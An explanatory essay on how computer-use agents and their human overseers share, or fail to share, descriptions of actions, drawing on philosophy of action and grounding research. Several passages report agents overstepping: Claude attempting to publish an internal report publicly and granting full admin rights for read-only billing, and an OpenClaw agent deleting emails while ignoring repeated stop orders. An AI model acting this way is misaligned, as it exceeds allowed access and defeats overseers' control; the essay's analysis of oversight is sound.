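# Shared representations of actions between human overseers and computer-use agents

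## What the agent and its overseer each see

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its user interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling. A person who wants a restaurant table or a train ticket describes the task in a sentence or two, and the agent works through the web pages the person would otherwise have used. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. Five of them, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, work mainly by operating a browser or a computer. The rest are chat applications with tools attached and platforms for automating office work, though some of these, such as ChatGPT Agent, also operate a browser.

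The overseer of a computer-use agent is the person who approves, watches, corrects or reviews what it does, and is usually the person who set the task. Agent and overseer share a representation of an action when they identify the same action, know the facts about it that would change the overseer's decision, and agree on what would count as its failure. Two people at one desk can point to things on the same screen, but an agent may receive the page as an image, as markup or as a list of controls, while its overseer looks at the rendered page, a log of steps, or a small dialog box with two buttons.

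A user might ask an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday. The purchase takes perhaps a dozen steps, and the agent and the user see different information at each one.

### The agent loop

The agent consists mainly of a large language model (LLM), which chooses the actions, and a harness, which *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) defines as "the code around the LLM". The harness gives the model a view of the page and carries out the actions the model chooses; the model has no other contact with the browser. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the harness as something that "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

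Model and harness work in a cycle, which Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, call a perception-action loop. With the museum's booking calendar open, one round goes like this:

1. Observe. The harness captures the current page and puts it into the model's input, along with the user's instruction.
2. Reason. The model generates some text about the state of the task: the calendar is open, the visit is on Saturday, so Saturday is the date to select.
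3. Choose an action. The model outputs a short structured request, such as a left click on a particular target.
4. Execute. The harness turns that request into a real click in the browser.
5. Observe again. The harness captures the page as it now stands, with Saturday selected, and returns it to the model as the result of the click.

In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the loop repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a preset number of rounds.

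Claude often returns a batch of actions in one round, such as a click in a search box, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness runs them in order until one fails. Because a batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write code to operate the interface, and a single piece of code can combine many actions with loops and conditions. "The next action" may therefore be a click, a series of clicks or a script, depending on how the developer built the harness.

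The model's input is also limited, and a long series of bulky page captures can overflow it or confuse the model. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that agents therefore commonly work from the most recent observation and the model's own earlier responses. If an agent built this way left the museum's opening-hours page five steps ago, it has only what the model wrote about that page at the time.

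### Three views of one button

The last page of the museum's booking form has a button that reads "Confirm". A harness can present that button to the model in three ways, none of them designed for agents. Iqbal points out that screenshots are for people, the document object model is for scripts, and the accessibility tree is for assistive technology such as screen readers.

A screenshot is a picture of the rendered page, in which the button is a coloured rectangle around the word "Confirm", centred, say, 640 pixels from the left edge and 580 from the top. Nothing in the image file labels the rectangle as a button, so the model has to infer that from shape, colour and position, as a sighted person does. These cues can also carry some meaning of their own. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers, Kulikowski and More expect an agent to treat a big "Delete" button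 with more caution than a small "Help" link.

The document object model, or DOM, is the browser's internal tree of everything on a page. The browser builds it from the page's markup, where the button might be as short as this:

`<button>Confirm</button>`

That line is nested inside other elements, and an agent can draw inferences from the nesting. Kulikowski and More note that if a "Buy Now" button sits inside the container for one product, an agent will assume that the button belongs to that product. The museum's button would sit inside the booking form, with the fields that the form submits.

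The accessibility tree is a simplified list of controls and labels that the browser derives from the DOM. Each entry can have four properties, which MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, gives as name, description, role and state. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* works through the case of a "Post Comment" button, and on the same pattern the museum's button has the role "button", the name "Confirm" and the state "focusable", which means that a keyboard user can move to it. A screen reader would announce a "Confirm button". An agent receives nearly the same thing as a line of text. In the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the line would be:

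`button "Confirm" [ref_15]`

The choice of view affects what the model receives at a given moment. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll before a button further down the page appears, whereas a text view can include the button from the start. Kang and colleagues add that the DOM can also expose content that the page hides from human visitors. Many current agents take a list of controls from the text and the layout from the screenshot, and the two do not always match.

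The view also determines how the model specifies its target. A model working from a screenshot gives coordinates in screenshot pixels, such as a left click at [640, 580]. If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it, it has to scale the coordinates back up before clicking. A model working from a text view gives an identifier, such as `ref_15`. The harness has already tagged each element and kept a table of the tags, so it looks up `ref_15` and clicks the matching element.

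A click at a coordinate lands on whatever is at that point when the click arrives. An element's identifier still refers to it after the layout shifts, but expires once the tab loads another page or the DOM changes materially. Anthropic advises developers to prefer identifiers where the page has a usable accessibility tree, and to use coordinates for things the tree does not describe, such as embedded video or an interface drawn as one image.

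Coordinates and tags contain nothing about museums, Saturdays or money. Someone who read only a list of them would learn almost nothing about what the agent had done, so an agent product has to give its overseer something else.

### What reaches the overseer

How much the overseer sees depends first on the role the product assigns. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy on which the user may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. Few people would want to stay at the operator's end, because an agent that needs a decision at every step saves little work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) starts from the same trade-off, in which a user who delegates an action often also delegates much of the process for knowing whether it was justified.

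The most direct source is a live view of the browser. 9to5Google (2026) described this view in auto browse, an agent feature Google added to Chrome. The agent works in a separate tab with a glow around it, where the user can watch it scroll and type, and a side panel lists the steps as they happen. The user can press a button to take over at any time. The live view stays available if the user switches to another tab, but nobody is watching it.

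A trace is the record of steps, reasons, summaries and screenshots that an agent system shows its overseer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a full trace in Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft. One panel shows the plan, with a description of every action under the step it belongs to. The overseer can collapse a step to replace its actions with a short summary. The other panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the task ends, a final report gives the answer and summarizes how the agent reached it.

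Other products arrange the same material differently. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 agent systems and found traces in the chat window, beside the cursor, and next to the part of the page where the agent was working. They also distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, which hands the task to the user, though the two controls often appear side by side. Some systems have a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision in sensitive places such as banking sites and email. In that mode, OpenAI's agents pause the screenshots they otherwise take at regular intervals.

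An approval request is a prompt that asks the overseer to allow an action or a plan before the harness carries it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a good one should contain:

- a plain-language summary of the action;
- a colour that marks how easily the user could undo it, from green to red;
- buttons to approve, reject or modify it;
- a panel that expands to show the agent's reasons;
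- a clear indication that the agent will wait if the user does not respond.

Products differ a good deal in when they ask for the user's approval, for example when buying a ticket. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and presses "Start Task". The agent is meant to ask again before it submits a form or sends a message, and it may hand the task back to the user to finalise a payment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent. Claude asks before each action in the first, checks its own actions for safety and asks only when needed in the second, and does not pause for approval in the third. Purchases are prohibited in all three. OpenAI tells developers who build their own agents to keep users in control of purchases. In its demonstration, an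 agent fills in a reservation and asks for approval before it submits the form.

So one product would refuse to buy the museum tickets, another would probably leave the final click to the user, and an agent like the one in OpenAI's demonstration would ask for approval before clicking. The approval request matters most in the third case, because the overseer contributes only a yes or a no to the purchase.

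### The moment before the click

Suppose the user has told such an agent, "Buy two tickets for the museum this Saturday." The agent has selected the date, set the number of visitors to two, filled in the user's details and reached the last page. The order comes to $60 and is non-refundable. The model has requested a click on "Confirm", and the harness is holding the click until the overseer responds.

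The model's input at this moment contains the user's sentence, the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available actions, the model's own notes and requests from earlier steps, and the latest reading of the page. If the harness supplied the accessibility tree, the relevant part might look like this:

```
heading "Your order" [ref_11]
text "2 adult tickets, Saturday" [ref_12]
text "Total $60.00" [ref_13]
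text "Tickets are non-refundable" [ref_14]
button "Confirm" [ref_15]
```

The page-reading function in Anthropic's browser tool has a filter that returns only interactive elements. The filter is off here, so the reading includes all five lines. With it on, the reading would include only the last line, and the price and refund terms would be in the input only if an earlier reading or a screenshot had captured them. The pending action is a left click on `ref_15`.

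The overseer's screen shows an approval request, "Complete the booking: 2 museum tickets, Saturday, $60", with buttons to approve or reject it. Beside the request is the trace, with entries such as "Selected Saturday" and "Set number of visitors to 2". The live view, in another tab, shows the order, the "Confirm" button and, in small grey type, the line about refunds, which the approval request leaves out. `ref_15` does not appear on the screen. The overseer also knows things that nobody has told the agent, such as whether the friend who is supposed to use the second ticket has said yes.

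The overseer can approve the action, stop it, or correct it by telling the agent to do something else. To do any of these, the overseer has to know which action it is. The model's request describes it as a click on `ref_15`, while the box on the screen describes it as completing a $60 booking. This leaves open whether these are one action or two, and which the overseer allowed by pressing "Approve".

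## One action under many descriptions

Philosophers have argued about this kind of question since the 1950s. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) held that an action can have many descriptions, and that the person doing it may know it under some but not others. In a passage reprinted in *Anscombe's Intention*, an online teaching essay from God and the Good Life, a man sawing a plank may not know that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank in front of him and sawing Smith's plank are still the same action.

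Donald Davidson took the same position in a 1963 essay, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. By this reasoning, clicking `ref_15` and completing a $60 booking are one action.

### One act or a tree of acts

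Alvin Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), defends the rival view that these are different acts, though closely related ones. He argues from the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. His playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly. Goldman makes a similar argument about what people do "by" doing something else. John alerts a burglar by turning on a floodlight, but he does not move his finger by turning it on, so Goldman concludes that alerting the burglar and moving his finger are different acts. Likewise, an agent buys tickets by clicking "Confirm" but does not click "Confirm" by buying tickets.

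Both views have awkward consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* objects that on Goldman's view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three pumpings. Goldman has a fair answer, using the example of a kiss. There is an act of kissing and an act of kissing tenderly, but only one of them is an instance of kissing and nothing more, so nobody has to count two kisses. On the one-action view, if a man's hand movements caused a poisoning, the movements seem to have caused themselves, because the movements and the poisoning are one event. Defenders can reply that such sentences are true and only sound odd, like "he married his widow". One of the positions in between would treat moving one's hands and moving them quickly as one action but the poisoning as another.

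The choice matters most when someone has to count actions. A man who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road has committed three offences in one stretch of driving, and Goldman argues that his theory easily explains why there are three. Courts must also avoid counting one offence twice, because a man who threw one punch should not be punished for both battery and aggravated battery. Anyone counting an agent's violations will face the same difficulty when one click breaks three rules.

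The choice between Davidson's view and Goldman's matters much less when the question is what an overseer approved, because Goldman shows how to translate between them. He arranges his many acts in a tree, where a person does each act by doing the one below it. The root is a basic act such as moving a finger. What Davidson calls one action is the root, or perhaps the whole tree. Davidson's wording is shorter and the tree keeps the descriptions in order, so it is convenient to speak of one action whose descriptions form a tree.

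In the museum case the root is the click that the harness carries out. Suppose that the friend who is meant to use the second ticket has not yet replied. Then all of these descriptions are true of the click:

| Description of the action | Does the model's input contain it? | Does the overseer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Click at [640, 580] | No, only the harness has the position | No |
| Click `ref_15` | Yes | No |
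| Press "Confirm" | Yes | Only in the live view |
| Complete a booking for two on Saturday | Yes | Yes, in the approval request |
| Spend $60 | Yes | Yes, in the approval request |
| Spend $60 that cannot be recovered | Yes | Only in the live view, in small grey type |
| Buy a ticket for a friend who has not replied | No | Yes, without any help from the screen |

### What an approval covers

A man flips a switch because he wants light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action, but the man's desire for light explains why he flipped the switch and not why he alerted the prowler. Reasons and intentions therefore attach to an action under a particular description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the wall hanging but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man. Philosophers call such contexts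 opaque because swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one.

Davidson was writing about what people intend to do themselves, so extending his account to approval of an agent's action needs an argument. An overseer normally approves an action for a reason, which includes a belief about what kind of action it is. The overseer here wants two tickets for Saturday, believes that the pending click will buy them, and presses "Approve". The overseer can believe this without having any belief about refunds, just as the man with the saw had none about Smith. The overseer therefore approved completing the booking but did not approve spending $60 that cannot be recovered, although there is only one click. On Goldman's view, the conclusion follows more directly, because completing the booking and spending the unrecoverable $60 are two acts, and the overseer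 approved only the first.

Pressing "Approve" also lets the agent's click go ahead, and the click happens under all its descriptions at once. If it sends a payment, the money is gone whatever the overseer had in mind. Davidson makes a parallel distinction about agency. Whether a person did something does not depend on how anyone describes it, but whether the person did it intentionally does. An overseer who presses "Approve" likewise allows the action under every description but approves it under only a few, so a record of the button press is good evidence of what the overseer allowed but poor evidence of what they approved.

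Overseers cannot use this to excuse everything. Anscombe discusses a man who knows the water he is pumping will poison the people in a house, but says he was only doing his job. She asks whether he can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. An overseer who had read the line about refunds could hardly disown it by saying they had only meant to approve a booking. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. God and the Good Life adds that it also matters what someone should have known. Whether a user should have opened another tab to look for small grey type probably depends as much on the product as on the user.

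### An upload and an administrator role

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains two cases that test the argument. Claude Code is a coding agent that works largely by running commands, and users have traditionally overseen it by answering approval requests. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action instead. Anthropic defends this change partly with a study in which human testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

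The "push" command sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic points out that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes, so the check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. "Push the code to the repository" accurately describes both the routine push and the leak. A developer who approved that description with the team's private repository in mind has not approved publishing the company's code, even if the harness runs exactly the command shown on the screen.

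Anthropic uses the push to illustrate a rule, but something similar happened inside the company. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. "Share the report" would have described both actions. The check blocked the second one and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

In the other case, also a real one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role, or bundle of permissions, that gives full administrative control of the whole cloud account. The check caught the mismatch and blocked the action. An administrator can presumably read the bills too, so "give access to billing" accurately described what Claude was about to do, but "read-only" did not. An overseer who saw only "Grant billing access" could not have detected the mismatch.

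Anthropic chose these incidents to show its check working, so they don't indicate how often such things happen. In these incidents, the wording left out facts that a person or program had to look up. "Push" doesn't specify who can read the repository, and "billing access" doesn't specify what else the role permits.

### The shopper's list and the detective's

Claude's choice of role was a mistake because it did not fit the request. A log can also be wrong, but in a different way. John Searle explains the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* with an example from Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and at the exit the two lists are identical.

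If the shopper took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his own list by changing "bacon" to "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because his purchases were supposed to match it. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, meaning whether the words are supposed to match the world, as in a report, or the world is supposed to match the words, as in a request.

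The user's request for two tickets for Saturday is like a shopping list, which sets out what the agent should do. The trace is like a detective's list, which records what the agent did. If the agent books Sunday and the trace reads "Booked Sunday", the trace is accurate and the purchase is a mistake. If the trace reads "Booked Saturday", the trace is wrong too, and correcting it doesn't fix the purchase. A plan in the trace starts out as a shopping list. If a system quietly revised the plan to match what the agent had done, the plan would become a detective's list, and an overseer who later compared it with the purchase would find no discrepancy.

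An approval request has both directions of fit. Before the overseer answers, "Complete the booking: 2 museum tickets, Saturday, $60" describes what the pending click will do, and the description should be true. Once the overseer approves, the same words are an instruction that the click should carry out. If the museum adds a $4 fee at the last moment, the description was false and the purchase breaks the instruction.

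Anscombe also considers a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what his workers are doing because he told them to do it, and the problem is how this can be knowledge if they do not carry out his orders. A user who has closed the live view is in much the same position. Such a user needs a record of what the agent did, like the detective's list, that was not copied from the shopping list of what it was meant to do.

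### What agent and overseer have to share

An agent and its overseer may favour different descriptions of the same action, even when all the descriptions are true. In *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987), the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner presented evidence that people identify their own actions at different levels, from how they are moving to why they are doing it. People tend to adopt a higher-level description when one is available, and to drop to a lower level when the action becomes hard to carry out. For instance, a practised driver might say she is going to work, and think about the clutch only on an icy hill.

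The finding is about people's own actions, and it is only a guess that it also applies when they watch an agent. If it does, a user whose bookings have always gone through will think of the click as making plans for Saturday, and will think about forms and buttons only after something has failed. The model's request always identifies what to click by an element reference such as `ref_15`.

An overseer and an agent can therefore share a representation of an action without using the same words or the same level of description. The cases so far support the three requirements in the opening definition: the same action, the same decision-relevant descriptions (true descriptions that would change the overseer's decision if known), and the same conditions of failure.

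Saying that an agent "knows" something can mean only that the information is available to the model and affects what it does. The argument here does not depend on whether a model has beliefs or intentions as a person does.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that the overseer and the agent have the same action in mind. Suppose the agent has booking forms open for two museums, each for two people on Saturday at $60. The overseer approves with the science museum in mind, but the harness is holding a click on the art museum's form. Every detail the overseer has checked is correct, but the overseer meant to approve a different click. In terms of the tree, the overseer and the agent must have the same root, though one may call it `ref_15` and the other "the booking".

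The push and billing role examples both depended on descriptions that were relevant to the overseer's decision. Which descriptions are relevant varies with the overseer and the circumstances. For example, Anthropic's check looks at the state of a repository before it allows a command that can discard unsaved changes, since the same command may destroy nothing or a week's work. Refund terms don't matter to a user who is certain to go.

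Two parties can know all the same facts and still disagree about whether an action failed, because they measure the result against different requests. Suppose both know that the museum will only confirm bookings by email within two days. An agent whose task is to submit the form has succeeded once the page shows that the request was received, but the user wanted tickets and does not have any. Under Anscombe's test, someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot accept "but then it won't happen" and keep the same intention. If told that the form will not secure any tickets, the user would have to change course, while an agent with the narrower task could carry on.

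Two people can share a representation of an action without knowing every description of it, which nobody could. Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, observes that people can ascribe indefinitely many meanings or intentions to behaviour. Anscombe's man at the pump is also casting a shadow that looks like a face and beating out a rhythm with the handle. The definition requires far less than knowing all these descriptions, since hardly any of them would change anyone's decision; for example, no user would cancel the tickets on learning which pixel the harness had clicked.

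A harder objection, and a correct one, is that overseers cannot list in advance the facts that would change their minds. The definition therefore works as a standard but not as a procedure, because agent and overseer can fall short of it without any sign that they have. Lists of common warning signs help. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a similar list for shopping would probably include refunds, but it would not include the friend. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague, because they have to leave room for circumstances that nobody can foresee, and that people understand each other by detecting and repairing differences as they go.

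The museum ticket purchase needs this kind of repair. The model's input contains the refund terms, and the overseer knows that the friend has not replied. Either fact alone need not change the decision. Together they mean that the click spends $30 on a nonrefundable ticket that may go unused, but neither the model nor the overseer can describe it that way until one gives the other the missing fact.

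## Common ground and the evidence for it

Suppose the user opens the other tab and reads the refund terms in small grey type. The terms are also in the model's input, but neither party has any sign that the other has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) begins with a similar case. Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but neither can rely on the other knowing. If Betty had written to them jointly, each could have relied on that.

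Two people, Fred and Barney, have mutual knowledge of a fact if each of them knows it. They have common knowledge if each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that he knows it, and so on without end. Some writers on language use both terms for common knowledge in this sense. Common ground is a looser notion. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) defines it as all the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share, and some of these may be false.

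The parties' assumptions about common ground affect what they say. If an agent has no sign that the user has seen the refund terms, it should mention them. A user who assumes the agent already knows about the friend will not bring the friend up.

Nobody can check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. By Clark's count, the first four levels alone contain 30 separate propositions for two people and 340 for four. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis proposed avoiding this problem by starting from an event that both people can use as a basis for common ground. If Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon, each has the information that they made the agreement. They need nothing further, because the agreement also indicates to each of them that they both have this information and that they both expect to be there at noon.

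An agent needs evidence from the user before it can treat the refund terms in an approval request as common ground. The harness can record that the terms appeared on the user's screen, but this doesn't show that the user read them.

### Presenting and accepting

Grounding is the process by which people add to their common ground. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for locating an element on a screen.) *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses a model by Clark and Edward Schaefer in which each contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it.

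"Grounding in Communication" (Clark and Brennan, 1991) includes a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Clark and Brennan argue that he succeeded in asking his question only once her answer showed that she had understood it, not when he finished the sentence. A listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without hearing it properly, hear it without understanding it, or understand it, and the speaker has to find out which.

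Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is met when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for what they are currently doing. The evidence they need therefore depends on their purpose. When callers to British directory enquiries received a telephone number, they repeated it back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make it useless. By the same standard, an agent needs better evidence of understanding before it makes a nonrefundable $60 purchase than before it opens a calendar.

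People also try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help fix it, rather than work out a perfect sentence. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?" and the listener supplies the right name, Allegra. An agent could do the same by asking "Two for Saturday, no refunds, all right?" and leaving the user to object, as long as objecting takes little effort.

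### What each display allows

How much an objection costs depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have:

- copresence, when two people share the same surroundings;
- visibility, when they can see each other;
- audibility, when they can hear each other;
- cotemporality, when one receives a message at about the time the other produces it;
- simultaneity, when both can send at once;
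- sequentiality, when their turns stay in order;
- reviewability, when the receiver can go back over a message;
- revisability, when the sender can change it before sending.

A telephone call has audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity and sequentiality. A letter has only reviewability and revisability.

When a medium lacks a feature, some ways of grounding take more time or effort. The sender puts effort into formulating and producing a message, and the receiver into taking it in and understanding it. Both bear the burden of starting an exchange, waiting through delays, managing without precise timing, changing speakers, pointing at things, and making and repairing mistakes.

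Clark and Brennan had two-way media between people in mind. The displays in an agent product mostly carry information in one direction, so their features need some adapting:

| Display | Main features | Main costs | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | Visibility in one direction, cotemporality | Constant attention, with no chance to go back | Nothing, unless the overseer steps in |
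| Trace | Reviewability, revisability | Reading a long record, and repairing mistakes late | Nothing, unless the overseer replies |
| Approval request | Sequentiality, revisability | Waiting, and fitting enough into a short description | One click |

People tend to deal with more at a time when they have a lasting record. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that people ground larger instalments by email or letter than in speech. An overseer with a trace may therefore read all dozen steps of a purchase together, after a wrong date at step three has carried through to the payment. The live view would have shown the wrong date at once, but only to someone watching, and the agent usually has no evidence that anyone was.

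### What a click on "Allow" shows

An overseer answers an approval request by clicking a button such as "Approve" or "Allow". In conversation, a fitting answer is among the best evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood will usually say something that does not fit. Clark and Brennan give an example from the Marx Brothers. When Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, he replies that he is very ticklish, which shows that he thinks she means touching him, not contacting him.

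An overseer clicks the same "Allow" button whether they have the right museum in mind, have the wrong one in mind, or have not read the request. The click is therefore closer to an "uh huh" than to an answer, and it is weaker evidence of understanding than an "uh huh" in conversation. A listener who says "uh huh" could have asked a question instead, which suggests that they had none. An overseer cannot ask a question through a box with two buttons. To find out whether the tickets are refundable, they have to reject the purchase or go and look.

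The agent learns little from a click on "Allow". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that overseers click it 95% of the time when they have understood a request and 90% of the time when they have not. If the chance that this overseer has understood was 50% before the click, the click raises it only to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. Suppose instead that the box asks the overseer to type the total, which appears only on the museum's page. If overseers who have understood get it right 95% of the time and the others 10%, a correct answer raises the chance from 50% to about 90%. Typing the total takes more effort, though, and a correct answer is evidence only that the overseer knows the price, not that they know about refunds.

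How often people click to approve actions without understanding them is an empirical question, though the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. The click is still good evidence of what the overseer allowed, which may be enough for a harness to proceed.

### A puzzle shared with a model

The agent can also help build common ground by asking questions, checking its assumptions and remembering corrections. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024) that the language models of the time did this less than people, and tended to presume common ground instead of building it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley drew on that work in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) to design a task in which presuming too much leads to visible mistakes.

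The task follows earlier experiments with pairs of people. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker builds it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them alike. They communicate by text. After a practice round, they solve four puzzles that use the same pieces in new arrangements, so a pair that settles on names for the pieces should get faster. Forty people each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's board.

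Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. Pairs without it used about as many words, and they asked for and made fewer clarifications and repairs, whereas pairs of people normally talk more to compensate for losing the shared view. Human Workers kept answering "done" and "ok" whether or not the Helper could see what they had done, and without the snapshots those replies gave the model about as much evidence as a click on "Allow".

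The model contributed to the problem. When one human Worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece. In another session, the human told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, but the model placed the same piece the wrong way round again in the next puzzle. GPT-4.1 also mentioned identifiers because the program that moved the pieces needed them, and some participants adopted them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0".

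The study is small, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026. Newer models may well ask better questions. The finding about people is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns how little they say when nothing on the screen shows them a mistake.

### Agreements that vanish and agreements nobody made

GPT-4.1 lost a correction between one puzzle and the next. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent lost a more important instruction while working on the real inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. OpenClaw is software for running an autonomous agent on one's own computer, and this agent used typed commands instead of clicks. Willison (2026) reproduces a post in which Yue said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

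In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Sharon Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, the agent began deleting emails. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asks what is going on at 6:00 pm and then sends three orders to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent keeps issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

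Yue's explanation was compaction, in which a harness replaces older parts of the model's input with a shorter summary to make room. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. She was not sure this explanation was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told another user that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

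If Yue is right, she and the agent had grounded the instruction as well as any conversation could. She gave it, and the agent acted on it for weeks. Then it dropped out of the agent's input, and she had no sign of this until the deletions started.

An agent can also make the opposite error and remember an agreement that the user never made. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this with invented conversation histories that span several months. In one history, the assistant offers to accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. In the first version, the user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In the second version, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent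 should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the second.

The benchmark has 160 such scenarios. Its main measure, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the agent both acts after an acceptance and asks after an ignored offer. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Chen and colleagues combined four language models with four memory systems, which store extracts from old conversations and retrieve them later. The best combinations scored 0.23.

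Some of the failures began when the memory system wrote its notes. After an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors and the user changed the subject, one system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models later acted on that preference without asking. In two complete personal agents, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user.

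Better memory would not be enough, though. When the models received the whole conversation history, sensitivity was between 0.03 and 0.14, and in 71% of the errors the evidence was available to them. The models also applied real agreements too broadly. One user accepted video for future calls "with Leah only", and three of the four models set up a video call with someone else without checking, even though that sentence was in their input.

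Sensitivity rose sharply when the researchers added a ledger of arrangements and a check against it before any consequential action. The ledger records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. With the full history available, one model's score rose from 0.06 to 0.56 and another's from 0.13 to 0.49, but both still failed on around half the pairs. All four models were small, inexpensive versions, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do. Real users are also less clear than the invented ones. In a collection of real chats, users implicitly accepted 41% of assistants' proposals and did not take up another 24%, and the agents in the study responded to those two cases in much the same way.

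### Coordination without mutual belief

All of this work takes a theory about what people believe of each other and applies it to software, but it is doubtful that a language model believes anything about its user's beliefs. Clark thinks that people know this and pretend that an artificial agent is a real one of an unusual kind, without a life history or membership of any community. They then try to establish common ground that fits the pretence. Poelitz and colleagues accept that it may make no sense to aim for mutual belief with a model. They add that a model might repeat its partner's name for a puzzle piece only because repetition is common in text, which would look as if the two had agreed on the name when they had not.

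They respond by measuring what the pair achieves. Neither partner has all the information, so they can complete the pattern reliably only by coordinating, whatever the model believes. That deals with the worry about repeated words, but success doesn't always show which partner did the work. A human Helper who can see the board can correct every misplaced piece, and the finished pattern will look the same as if the model had understood each instruction. Similarly, the people who learned the identifiers did the adapting themselves.

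The matched histories in the memory study are a better test. Both versions end with the same invitation and differ only in how the user answered the earlier offer. If an agent reliably accepts in one case and asks in the other, it is responding to whether the user agreed. Researchers can establish this without settling whether the agent has beliefs.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining common ground in terms of commitments instead of mental states. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a passenger who gets into a taxi commits to paying and the driver commits to driving, whatever either of them is thinking. On this view, an agent and its user need a reliable record of who has agreed to what, which is close to what the ledger provides. Software may not be able to make commitments, but a company can build an agent that follows the record.

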